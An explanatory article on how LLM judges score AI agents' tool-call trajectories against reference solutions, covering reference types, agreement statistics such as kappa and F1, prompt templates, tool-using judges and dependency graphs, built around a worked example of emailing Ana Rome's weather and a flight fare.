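# LLM judges that score agent solutions against reference solutions: how they work and where they fail

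## Agents, reference solutions and LLM judges

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks, such as finding a flight or drawing a map from population data, that a language model has to carry out by using software. Many benchmarks store a correct solution for each task and use a second language model, called an LLM (large language model) judge, to decide whether an attempt succeeded by comparing it with that solution. Companies and researchers rank agents by scores calculated from the judge's verdicts. The comparison is difficult because two correct solutions to the same task can take the same steps in a different order, pass different values to the same tools, or have almost no steps in common.

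### An example task

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools over several steps. The model writes a request, the surrounding software executes it and returns a result, and the model reads that result before it goes on. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and the values the model passes to the tool are the call's arguments.

Suppose someone asks an agent to email Ana the weather in Rome on 3 May and the price in euros of the cheapest direct flight there from Oslo that day. The agent has a weather service, a flight search that normally gives prices in Norwegian kroner, a currency converter and an email program. Written as code, a good solution looks like this:

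```
weather = get_weather(city="Rome", date="2026-05-03")
fare    = search_flights(origin="Oslo", destination="Rome",
                         date="2026-05-03", direct=True)
price   = convert_currency(amount=fare, source="NOK", target="EUR")
send_email(to="Ana", body=[weather, price])
```

An agent's trajectory is the record of its run, including its tool calls, their results and its final reply. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, defines it as the sequence of messages and tool calls the agent produces. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, separates the trajectory from the outcome, because an agent can finish by saying it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

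A reference solution is a solution that the makers of a benchmark take to be correct. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task, since it proves that the task is solvable and that the scoring works. Many benchmarks also score other solutions against it. The four calls above can serve as the reference solution for Ana's email. Four is a modest number. *PhGPO* (2026), a paper on planning long chains of tool calls, reports that the reference solutions in three benchmarks average from about three to about thirteen calls.

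A candidate solution is the agent's own solution, the one under examination. Here are five candidates for the same task.

| Candidate | What the agent did | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Searched for flights first and looked up the weather second | Yes |
| B | Sent the email before converting the fare | No |
| C | Followed the reference's steps, but searched for flights on 4 May | No |
| D | Called `search_flights` with an extra argument, `currency="EUR"`, and made no conversion | Yes |
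| E | Followed the reference's steps, but wrote the date as "3 May 2026" | Yes |

A is correct because the weather lookup and the flight search don't need each other's results. B contains the same four calls as the reference, but the agent sent the email before it had a euro price, so Ana got either a price in kroner or a number that the agent made up. C gives her a real fare for the wrong day, in an email that reads well. For D and E, we assume that the flight search accepts a currency and returns prices in it, and that the tools read both ways of writing a date.

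*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests judges rather than agents, breaks correctness into four parts: the right tools, well-formed arguments, an order in which each call comes after the calls whose results it needs, and coverage of everything the user asked for. A solution can fail on one part and pass the others. B fails only on order, and C fails only on one argument. A judge that is good at spotting one of these faults may miss the other.

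An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score a candidate solution. Judging is reference-based if the prompt includes the reference solution, and reference-free if the judge sees only the task and the candidate, perhaps with descriptions of the tools. Evaluation software often supports both. In LangChain's package, for example, the reference is optional.

### What a reference can consist of

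The simplest kind of reference is a final answer. For Ana's email, that would be the forecast and the fare in euros. This works when a question has one right answer, and a program can then often check it without a judge. But a final answer doesn't show how the agent reached it, so a lucky guess at the fare looks the same as a fare found by searching. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) therefore measures the agent's trajectory as well as checking its answer.

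An end state describes how the world should look after the run, for example with one new email to Ana that has the right contents. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images and tools, gives the judge criteria for completing the task and a list of differences in the database. An end state doesn't specify how the agent should reach it, which suits candidates A, D and E. It works less well for tasks where the right end state is hard to tell from no change at all.

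A recorded trajectory is more specific. Verma and colleagues supply one for each of their 3,808 task records, after programs have checked its structure and arguments. But a single trajectory shows only one way to succeed, and it doesn't show which steps were unnecessary. For example, the four calls for Ana's email don't show that the conversion could have been done inside the flight search.

Giving each task several reference trajectories partly fixes this. *GeoBenchX* (Krechetova and Kochedykov, 2025), a benchmark of map-making and geographic analysis, has one or more reference solutions for each of about 200 tasks. Language models drafted the solutions, and the two researchers reviewed and rewrote every one. One task asks for a comparison of freshwater withdrawal between African countries with and without significant railway networks. An agent could reasonably draw two separate maps, combine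 both quantities in one map, or choose a threshold for "significant" and compute statistics for the two groups. It could also refuse because the user hasn't said what "significant" means. The benchmark represents refusal as a single call to a tool named `reject_task`, and an empty list of calls means that the model can answer from what it already knows. The references also include comments for the judge on which variations matter. For Ana's email, adding D's three calls as a second reference would settle how to score D, but it wouldn't help with other paths that nobody had thought of.

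The last kind of reference is a list of milestones, which are intermediate results that any good solution has to reach. For Ana they might be a forecast for 3 May, a direct fare for that day, the fare in euros, and an email with both. D reaches two of them in one call, which a milestone list allows. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) includes a method that, in one of its two modes, has a language model split the task into necessary subgoals. The judge then looks for each subgoal in a moving window of screenshots from the phone. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), on agents that operate a desktop computer, the judge assesses every step. It has to name the subgoal that the step aims at, decide whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and decide whether the agent made progress on it or completed it. A run can have hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. When a model writes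 the milestones, as in the phone example, any milestone that isn't necessary will cause the judge to fail correct solutions that skip it. This kind of reference therefore needs checking as much as the others.

### From comparing text to judging meaning

The simplest way to use a reference is to compare its text with the candidate's. Requiring a word-for-word match would fail all five candidates above, including the three correct ones. BLEU and ROUGE, which researchers developed for translations and summaries, are less strict and score a text by the words and short phrases it shares with a reference. They would put C close to the top, since it differs from the reference by one digit, and D lower, since it lacks a whole line. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) criticizes such measures in general for following surface form and missing answers that mean the same thing in different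 words.

Programs can compare tool calls more flexibly than this, for instance by ignoring their order. Anthropic says code-based checks are fast, cheap and reproducible, but that their main weakness is failing on valid variations nobody expected. Comparing results instead of steps isn't always practical either. In Krechetova and Kochedykov's tasks, an agent might return several maps, a table and a paragraph of text, so they had judges compare the solutions rather than the results and decide whether the candidate and reference were equivalent in meaning.

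The method came from the evaluation of chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, instead of people to grade answers to 80 open-ended, two-part questions. They added references because GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions. They tested it on ten such questions, showing the two answers in both orders to make 20 trials, and it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers in the prompt misled it. Telling the judge to work out the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, but it often copied the candidate's mistake into its own working. They then had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call, without seeing the candidate answers, and put that solution into the judge's prompt as a reference,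 which reduced the failures to 3.

Twenty trials are too few to say how large the benefit is. The judge wrote the reference itself, and no person checked it. The reference helped because the judge wrote it without seeing the answers it was about to grade. Badshah and Sajjad later limited the judge's task to comparing a candidate's answer with a reference answer. The prompt contains the question and both answers, and the judge returns true or false with an explanation.

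Researchers began using LLM judges on tool-using agents in the same year, but without reference solutions. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested agents on a collection of more than 16,000 real web services. They considered a fixed reference for each task infeasible because the services change over time and there are infinitely many possible solution paths. Their evaluator, ToolEval, used ChatGPT's verdicts to calculate a pass rate and a win rate. For the pass rate, ChatGPT looked at one solution path and decided, under detailed rules, whether the agent had done what the user asked. An agent that gave up after trying everything and finding nothing useful could still pass. For the win rate, ChatGPT compared two paths and chose the better one by criteria that included the richness and accuracy of the final answer, the number of milestones reached and the number of redundant calls.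 ToolEval collected at least four verdicts on each path and used the majority.

ChatGPT's verdicts matched those of human annotators in 87.1% of cases for the pass rate and 80.3% for the win rate. Qin and colleagues acknowledged that human experts often disagreed over which path was better, with one preferring a quick route with few calls and another a path that cross-checked its information. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), which used a revised version of the pass rate, reported that its absolute level depended heavily on the version of GPT involved. Later benchmarks such as *GeoBenchX* also used an LLM judge, but again had it compare solutions with references. Verma and colleagues object that the builders of such benchmarks treated the judge as an implementation detail and reported its reliability as one overall figure from a small sample.

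### One candidate or two

ToolEval's two measures correspond to the two basic forms of judging: pointwise, where the judge scores one candidate by itself, and pairwise, where it compares two and picks the better one. A reference can be used with either form, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, lists reference-guided scoring as a third format.

Zheng and colleagues point out that in pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, so ten agents make 45 pairs on every task and twenty make 190. Pointwise scores avoid this growth, but they can miss small differences and may change more than pairwise preferences do when the judge model changes. For agents, *BabelJudge* (2026) describes comparing two trajectories as the standard approach. It tests judges by pairing a correct reference trajectory with a deliberately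 damaged copy.

Scoring against a reference is usually pointwise: the prompt contains two solutions, but the judge grades only the agent's. Benchmarks that measure whether the agent did the task need pointwise scoring because a pairwise comparison doesn't answer that question. A judge comparing candidates B and C could pick the better one even though both are wrong. A judge choosing between candidate A and the reference would have to base its choice on a difference that doesn't matter.

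### Wrong verdicts and how to count them

A judge can accept a wrong solution, such as C (a false pass), or reject a correct one, such as D (a false fail). Scoring by fixed rules produces both errors too. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks, two scored by program and two by LLM judge. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts, or 18.5%.

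In one false fail, a user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost in total. The agent answered $708, the sum of the two that remained. The scoring program failed the run because it searched the reply for "1628", a total that wrongly included reservations the user had asked to cancel. The agent's tool calls and answer were all correct. In one false pass, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent passed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The database hadn't changed, the scoring rules did not explicitly require the return, and the run passed.

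The usual measure of a judge's quality is agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. This share can depend heavily on whether ties are counted. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

Chance is the other difficulty. Two raters who hand out verdicts at random will still agree much of the time, and the more so if both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

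κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a human expert each pass 70% of the candidates and agree on 80% of them. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass a candidate in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both would fail it in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree 58% of the time by chance. Kappa is the 22 points by which they beat chance divided by the 42 points possible, or 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both raters instead passed 90% of the candidates and still agreed on 80%, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would drop to −0.11.

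Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference in practice. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several media, reports a Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, of 0.41 between its judge and human annotators. Both marked between 50% and 60% of outputs correct, so chance agreement was near 50%, which implies raw agreement of roughly 70%. Many researchers call a kappa above 0.61 "substantial", a convention based on a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *MMPCBench* (2026) relies on that threshold when it describes its own judges as reliable.

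Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly false passes or false fails. If 70 of 100 candidates are correct, a judge whose only mistakes are ten false passes gets a kappa of 0.74, and one whose only mistakes are ten false fails gets 0.78. These kappas are close, but the agents' measured success rate is 80% with the first judge and 60% with the second.

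## How the judge makes its comparison

False passes and false fails can arise at several points between an agent's run and the benchmark's final result, and much of that process is ordinary software. One program converts the run to text and puts it in a prompt with the task and the reference. The judge replies, and another program extracts the score. Candidate A is a useful example here because it is correct but makes its first two calls in the opposite order from the reference.

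### From a run to a prompt

As text, candidate A's trajectory could look like this, with an invented fare and forecast:

```
1. search_flights(origin="Oslo", destination="Rome",
                  date="2026-05-03", direct=True)
   result: 1180 NOK
2. get_weather(city="Rome", date="2026-05-03")
   result: 21 °C, sunny
3. convert_currency(amount=1180, source="NOK", target="EUR")
   result: 100.30 EUR
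4. send_email(to="Ana", body="Rome on 3 May: 21 °C, sunny.
                  Cheapest direct flight: 100.30 euros.")
   result: sent
```

Software packages differ in how much of the run they keep. LangChain's AgentEvals scores agent runs that a developer supplies as a list of messages from the user, the agent and the tools. The agent's messages include the name and arguments of each tool call (*AgentEvals*, Python Package Index). Strands Agents, another toolkit for building agents, has a *Trajectory Evaluator* that can reduce the run to the name, input and result of each call. This keeps a long run from exceeding the judge's context, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

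The software then fills in a template, a text with empty slots. In the code in LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations*, the developer passes the judge two lists of messages, `outputs` for the candidate and `reference_outputs` for the reference. The templates in OpenEvals, a companion package on PyPI, are plain text that a developer can print and edit. For candidate A, the filled-in prompt would look roughly like this:

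```
TASK         Email Ana the weather in Rome on 3 May and the price in
             euros of the cheapest direct flight there from Oslo that day.
TOOLS        get_weather(city, date), search_flights(origin, ...), ...
REFERENCE    get_weather, search_flights, convert_currency, send_email
             (each with its arguments)
CANDIDATE    search_flights, get_weather, convert_currency, send_email
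             (each with its arguments and result)
INSTRUCTION  How to use the reference, what to score, how to reply
```

LangChain's *EVAL_TEMPLATE*, an older template, puts the first four blocks in a slightly different order: tool descriptions, question, reference, and trajectory. The order of the blocks can influence the verdict.

Some verdicts depend on the tool descriptions. Verma and colleagues give their judges the full schema (a formal description of the arguments) for every available tool, and each of their tasks comes with 8 to 19 tools. Strands Agents recommends short descriptions to save space, but these can omit information the judge needs. Candidate D is correct only because `search_flights` accepts a `currency` argument, which can't be determined from the description "searches for flights".

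### From an instruction to a score

The instruction has to explain how the judge should use the reference. In the worked example for AgentEvals' reference-based prompt, a user asks for the weather in SF. The reference calls the weather tool with "San Francisco", and the candidate calls it with "SF". The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, returned `true` and commented that neither the abbreviation nor a different way of writing degrees affected correctness. A judge would need the same kind of tolerance to accept candidate E's date.

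The same documentation on PyPI has a sample prompt that developers can adapt for agents built as graphs of steps. Its rubric, or list of scoring criteria, requires that the steps make logical sense and show clear progression, that the run be perfectly efficient with no more than one tool call, and that the trajectory be equivalent in meaning to the reference if there is one. A judge that applied this rubric to Ana's email would have to fail all five candidates and the reference, since no single call completes the task. The sample suits an agent with one search tool. On a longer task, it would produce false fails that no reference could prevent. The judge would also have to decide whether A's order matters to being "equivalent in meaning", unless the prompt adds that other valid paths are acceptable.

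Verma and colleagues have their judge give a more detailed verdict. It scores the four parts of correctness (tools, arguments, sequence and coverage) separately, each at 0, 0.5 or 1. It returns the scores, a one-sentence reason for each and an overall assessment in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Candidate A should get 1 on all four parts. But a judge that compares the two lists position by position will find that the first two calls don't match and may give 0.5 or 0 for sequence, which would lower A's average to 0.875 or 0.75.

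Averaging the four scores can also make a wrong solution look nearly right. Candidate B's only fault is the order of its calls, so a judge could give it 1 on three criteria and 0 on sequence, for an average of 0.75. Candidate A, which is correct, could get the same score from an overly literal judge. Verma and colleagues, whose purpose is to compare judges, weight the four criteria equally and report that their ranking of judges changed little under other weightings. A benchmark meant to measure whether Ana got what she asked for would do better to require full marks on every criterion, or to have the judge give a separate pass or fail.

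Other packages require less output from the judge. AgentEvals returns true or false with a comment by default, but developers can choose a continuous score from 0 to 1 or a fixed list of allowed scores instead. The judge in Strands Agents returns a score from 0 to 1, a pass or fail, and a reason. A program extracts the verdicts or scores and averages them over the tasks. If our five candidates were a whole benchmark, an accurate judge would produce a success rate of 60%, while one whose only mistake was failing A because of its order would produce 40%.

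### The reference as a guide or as a target

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested how much the wording of the judge's prompt matters when it evaluates written answers to instructions, rather than tool calls. They wanted judges whose verdicts could be used to train other models. In their main experiment, the judge receives an instruction, a reference answer and two candidate answers, and picks the better candidate.

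Two prompts, RefEval and RefMatch, use the reference differently. With RefEval, the judge uses the reference as a guide to quality. It decides which answer follows the instruction better and checks facts, especially numbers, against the reference. It also considers what makes the reference successful and how closely each answer matches those strengths, and it marks down material that isn't in the reference. With RefMatch, the judge picks the answer that is more similar to the reference in meaning and style.

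Given candidates C and D, RefMatch would favor C, the wrong solution, for the same reason that word-overlap measures do. RefEval at least directs the judge to the wrong digit in C's date, though its rule against extra material could also count against D's extra argument.

The main experiment used eleven open-weight models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, as judges. The researchers took pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had already marked the better answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the reference answers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Accuracy is the share of the judge's choices that matched the human ones, averaged over the two orders and the five datasets. In a separate test, GPT-4o was the judge and used its own references.

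| Prompt | Use of the reference | Accuracy, 11 open models | Accuracy, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier basic prompt | No reference | 72.3% | 86.9% |
| The researchers' own prompt | No reference | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| Earlier reference prompt | Included with little guidance | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| RefMatch | Target of similarity | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| RefEval | Guide to quality | 79.1% | 87.6% |

The earlier reference prompt and RefEval gave the open models the same references, so the 5.1-point difference between them comes from the instructions. Better references made little difference with the earlier prompt. The open models reached 73.3% with references they wrote themselves and 74.0% with GPT-4o's.

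Weak judges gained the most from RefEval. Mistral-7B, one of the smallest, rose from 47.0% with the basic prompt to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B only went from 85.2% to 85.9%. One model, Qwen-2.5-14B, did slightly better with the researchers' own reference-free prompt than with RefEval. All of these models are old now, and GPT-4o's results are probably the better guide to what a strong judge gains. GPT-4o gained less than a point from RefEval and lost more than two from RefMatch. A judge that can already assess the answers gains little from a reference it wrote itself, and an instruction to look for similarity can distract it from quality.

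A strong judge may still benefit from a reference that is better than its own. Shi, Liu and colleagues had people correct some of GPT-4o's references for the hardest dataset, whose makers chose answers to mislead judges. GPT-4o's accuracy there was 85.4% without a reference, 86.8% with RefEval and its own references, and 88.4% with the corrected ones. The pattern was almost the same for GPT-4.1. Poor references barely helped a capable judge. On four of the datasets, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2% without references, 83.4% with references from a weak 7-billion-parameter model, and 85.6% with GPT-4o's.

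The researchers also tested pointwise scoring, which is what agent benchmarks mostly need. The judge rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher rating counted as its choice. RefEval raised the average accuracy of the eleven open models from 67.8% to 73.6%, and that of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from 80.0% to 81.7%. The benefit therefore isn't limited to pairwise comparison, but it is less certain to carry over to trajectories, because a single wrong character can make a tool call wrong and rarely does that to a paragraph.

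### What the judge sees of the run

A judge told to check the numbers can't do so if the prompt leaves them out. Developers choose how much of the run to include, which limits the faults the judge can find. LangChain lets them store either the full message history or only the agent's messages as the reference. Strands Agents suggests keeping trajectories as short as possible, for example by extracting only the tools' names, and its sample task stores the expected trajectory as a list of two names. The table shows how different choices would affect the judging of the two wrong solutions to Ana's task.

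| What the judge sees | B: email sent before the conversion | C: flight on 4 May |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's final reply | Hidden if the reply only says that the email has gone out | Hidden in the same case |
| Tool names in order | Visible | Hidden, because the names match the reference |
| Calls with arguments | Visible | Visible |
| Full trajectory with results | Visible, and the judge can see where the price came from | Visible |
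| End state, here the email | Visible if the price is in kroner, but hard to spot if the agent invented a price in euros | Visible only if the email gives the flight's date or the judge knows the right fare |

A longer trajectory costs more to judge and contains more that could distract the judge, so more material isn't always better. In Ana's task, the judge could catch both errors from the tool calls and their arguments alone. But if an agent made the right calls and then misreported the results, the judge would need to see the results too.

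The judge in Strands Agents can also call three small matching programs, which check whether the expected steps match exactly, appear in the right order with extras allowed, or all appear in any order. Candidate A fails the first two checks and passes the third, so no expected step is missing, but the judge still has to decide whether the order matters. If the developer uses the sample rubric from the documentation, A gets 0.5 for using the right tools in the wrong order.

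### A judge that can check for itself

All the judges described so far work from text that someone else has selected. An agent-as-a-judge has tools to gather evidence itself, for example by opening the file that the agent was supposed to edit. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of judge with ordinary LLM judges on 155 tasks and 516 trajectories, each labeled as a success or failure. The tasks involve searching the web, working with files and databases, and editing slides, documents and spreadsheets.

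In one example, a user asked for the release date of the latest version of a technical report, and the agent answered 9 August 2025. A judge without tools said it couldn't confirm the date, but a judge with a browser opened the report's page, saw that the date was 19 September, and failed the answer. A stored reference with the right date would also have let a judge catch the error, but this judge found the date itself.

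Tasks that change files or programs need more preparation, because the agent's run is over and its environment may be gone. The researchers therefore start from the original state and replay the recorded actions in order until the environment is as the agent left it. The judge then inspects it. The researchers kept only the office tasks that ended in the same state each time.

They measured judges by F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the solutions passed by the judge that are really correct, and recall is the share of the correct solutions that the judge passes:

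F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Giving the judges tools to access the environment raised the F1 score of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, rose from 64.5 to 77.3. That put DeepSeek ahead of the best judge without tools, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75.1, but GPT-5-mini still fell short of it. These scores are less impressive than they may sound, because F1 gives no credit for correct rejections, and a judge that passed everything would score 67 on a set where half the solutions are correct.

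The gains varied a lot by type of task. GPT-5-mini went from 45.1 to 76.3 on slides, but only from 65.5 to 67.3 on databases. One possible reason is that a database trajectory already records the commands and their output, while a log of clicks shows little of how a slide looks. DeepSeek's scores rose as the researchers raised its limit on rounds of interaction from 1 to 32, most steeply at the low end. More reasoning didn't help as reliably. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 with low effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high.

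Giving the judge more input sometimes made it perform worse. On word-processor tasks, GPT-5-mini scored 76.9 with screenshots alone and 54.5 when it also received a text description of everything on the screen. There were only 24 word-processor trajectories, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, showed a similar drop. On spreadsheet tasks, both models did best with screenshots and text together.

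For Ana's email, a judge with tools could read the sent message, repeat the flight search for 3 May and find that C's fare is for another day. It would have to do this soon after the run, because fares change. Shi, Wang and colleagues left travel and shopping out of their search tasks because prices there change too quickly for a repeatable test. A fare stored in a reference also goes out of date, unless the benchmark runs on a fixed copy of the flight data.

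### Several references

Suppose the makers of the benchmark add D's three calls as a second reference. They can put both references into one prompt and ask the judge for a single judgement on whether the candidate matches either. Or they can run a separate judgement for each reference and keep the better result, so that D passes if it matches either one.

Keeping the best result reduces false fails, because a correct solution gets several chances to find its match. A wrong solution also gets several chances. If the judge wrongly accepts a bad candidate in 5% of comparisons and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in three comparisons is

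1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

With five references, the rate would be 22.6% if the errors were independent. In practice they won't be fully independent, because the same judge reads the same candidate each time, and a judge that overlooks C's date once will probably overlook it again. With three references, the real rate should therefore lie between 5% and 14.3%.

A majority vote lowers the false-pass rate instead. Under the same assumptions, at least two of three comparisons go wrong only 0.7% of the time. But voting relies on each reference being a fair standard for every correct solution. If two of the three references convert the fare in a separate step and the third does it inside the flight search, a strict judge will reject D twice and accept it once, so D will lose the vote. It is therefore better to vote when the references are versions of the same solution and to keep the best result when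 they take different approaches.

Shi, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of extra references on their eleven open-weight judges. They had four more models, from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, write references alongside GPT-4o's. In one method, the judge compared the two answers separately with each reference and a majority vote decided. In the other, the judge saw three references in a single prompt and looked either for overall similarity to the set or for the best match with any one of them. These are the results on four of the datasets:

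| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RefEval, one reference | 78.2% |
| RefEval, one judgement per reference, majority vote | 78.9% |
| RefMatch, one reference | 77.0% |
| RefMatch, one judgement per reference, majority vote | 77.9% |
| Three references in one prompt, overall similarity | 76.2% |
| Three references in one prompt, best single match | 74.8% |

Voting gained less than a point but required several times as many judgements, and a gain that small could be due to chance. Putting three references in one prompt did worse than using one. The fairest comparison is with RefMatch, which also looks for similarity. Most of the loss came from the dataset built to mislead judges, where accuracy fell from 74.1% to about 68%. A misleading answer may be more likely to resemble one of the references when there are more of them.

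However, these references were all different models' attempts at the same answer, and the judges were choosing between two texts. The experiment doesn't measure how much a second reference helps with a solution like D, which is correct but takes a path missing from the first reference. That benefit could be much larger than a point on tasks with several good paths and zero on tasks with only one.

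## Reordered steps

Candidates A and B both contain the reference's four calls in a different order, but only A is correct. A scoring method therefore has to accept some reorderings and reject others. Programs that compare two lists of calls have trouble telling them apart, because a list doesn't show which calls needed the results of earlier ones.

### Matching by fixed rules

Besides its LLM judge, AgentEvals includes a rule-based matcher with four modes, which LangChain recommends for well-defined workflows. By default, the matcher treats two calls as equal only if they use the same tool with the same arguments. Agents rarely word an email identically, so all five candidates would probably fail in every mode. Developers can change how the matcher compares arguments, and the table below assumes it compares only tool names.

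| Mode | What it requires | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | The reference's calls in the reference's order | C, E |
| Unordered | The reference's calls in any order | A, B, C, E |
| Superset | All of the reference's calls, with extra calls allowed | A, B, C, E |
| Subset | No calls beyond those in the reference | A, B, C, D, E |

None of the four modes separates A from B, because each applies to the whole trajectory. LangChain suggests strict mode for an agent that has to look up a policy before it authorizes an action, and unordered mode for one that checks both the weather and the events in a city. Ana's task combines these two situations, because the weather and the flight can come in either order but the conversion has to come before the email.

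### Four rule-based scores

Verma and colleagues compare their LLM judges with a program that gives partial credit. It calculates a score from 0 to 1 for each of the four parts of correctness. For tool selection, it counts the tools that appear in only one of the two solutions:

tool selection = 1 − (missing tools + extra tools) / (tools in the reference)

If the result is negative, the score is 0. For parameter structure, each of the candidate's calls gets 1 if its argument names are the same as in the reference's call to that tool. It gets 0.5 if it has all of those names plus some extra ones, and 0 if a name is missing or the reference doesn't use the tool. The score is the average over the candidate's calls. The other two scores are simple fractions:

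sequence = (positions where both lists have the same tool) / (calls in the reference)

coverage = (reference tools that the candidate used) / (tools in the reference)

These are the results for Ana's email:

| Candidate | Correct? | Tool selection | Parameter structure | Sequence | Coverage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flights before weather | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| B: email before conversion | No | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
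| C: wrong date | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: no separate conversion | Yes | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| E: date written differently | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The harmless reordering and the harmful one tie because each matches the reference at two positions, A at 3 and 4 and B at 1 and 2. C gets full marks because the program checks the names of arguments but not their values. D comes last, although it is correct and one call shorter than the reference. The missing `convert_currency` call lowers three of its scores. The extra argument lowers its flight search score to 0.5, so its parameter score is (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3.

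Comparing positions also lowers the score more when an extra call comes earlier. If an agent looked up Ana's address and then made the reference's four calls, all four would be one place late and the sequence score would be 0. If it made the same lookup just before the email, the score would be 0.75.

Such cases may be uncommon in AgentJudgeBench. Human annotators, one per record, reviewed the program's results for 120 hard records and accepted 117 of the sequence scores. But they saw each score before accepting or rejecting it, which could have made them more likely to agree.

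### The cost of a fixed order

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows that a fixed order can be a poor fit for a real agent. The agent handles refund requests at a simulated customer-support desk. The main rule checker enforces eight rules, some of which concern order. For example, the agent can't issue a refund until an eligibility check returns a positive result.

Mohammadi later tried a ninth rule that requires one whole sequence: identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, issue a refund or escalate the case, and reply. The rule caught all 50 planted faults in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. It flagged none of 100 correct runs, but all of those came from a script that follows exactly this sequence. When a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, acted as the agent, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs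 that the main checker passed.

Some of the 27 fails may have been correct. The agent escalated the case more than once in 25 runs, escalated without checking eligibility in 17, and looked up the customer twice in 2, with some runs in more than one group. A looser version of the rule, which allows extra calls, still flagged the 17 runs without an eligibility check. The other ten reached the right outcome and only repeated a step.

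Whether the 17 were wrong depends on how one reads the desk's written procedure. Under it, the agent must check eligibility before any money moves, and escalating a case moves none. But the agent must also escalate when a customer isn't eligible, which is hard to know without checking. A rule that only compares sequences can't settle this, because someone first has to decide which steps depend on the check.

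### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph records those decisions. It is a diagram with an arrow from one step to another wherever the later step needs the earlier one. For Ana's email it looks like this:

```
get_weather ---------------------------+

+--> send_email
search_flights --> convert_currency ---+
```

A program can check a candidate's order one arrow at a time. The order is valid if the step at the start of each arrow comes before the step at its end. Four calls can come in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The email has to be last, which leaves 6, and the flight search has to come before the conversion, which leaves 3:

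- weather, flights, conversion, email (the reference)
- flights, weather, conversion, email (candidate A)
- flights, conversion, weather, email

B sends the email before the conversion, which violates an arrow in the graph, so the graph accepts A and rejects B. The graph defines a partial order, which means it fixes the order of some pairs of steps and leaves others free. The benchmark's makers could instead store all three orders as separate references, but that quickly becomes impractical. A task with five independent lookups followed by one email has 120 valid orders, while its graph has only five arrows.

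Someone or something has to specify which steps depend on others. *Cutscene Agent* (2026) takes these dependencies from the rules of its tools. Its agents build animated 3D scenes, and they have to add a character before they can animate it. A program can check these dependencies in any run without a reference solution. Tool rules wouldn't be enough for Ana's task, though. An email program accepts any text, so its rules don't require the conversion to come first.

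Another method infers arrows from a recorded run. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compares the argument values of each call with the results of earlier calls. In candidate A's run, the converter receives 1180, the fare that the flight search returned, so the method would draw an arrow between the two calls. Because some matches are coincidences, the method ignores values of fewer than three characters and uninformative words such as status labels, and has an LLM check the remaining matches. It would still miss dependencies in which no value passes between the calls, such as when an agent reads a policy before authorizing an action but copies nothing from the policy into the next call.

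Some benchmarks get part of the same information from how an agent groups its calls. Many agents can request several calls in one turn, before seeing any results, so those calls can't depend on one another's results. *M^3-Bench* (2025) treats the calls within a turn as an unordered set, so swapping them doesn't change the score. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation package, matches the candidate's calls to the reference's in any order, then scores the grouping into turns separately. In one of its examples, three runs have the same F1 score for their calls and differ only in how they group them. If Ana's reference requested the weather and the flights together, a scorer could tell that their order doesn't matter. But the reference makes one call at a time, which is equally correct, so its grouping doesn't show whether the order matters.

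### Matching milestones

The steps in a dependency graph don't have to be tool calls. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, a benchmark from Apple, used milestones instead. In one task, a user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The task has four milestones:

1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
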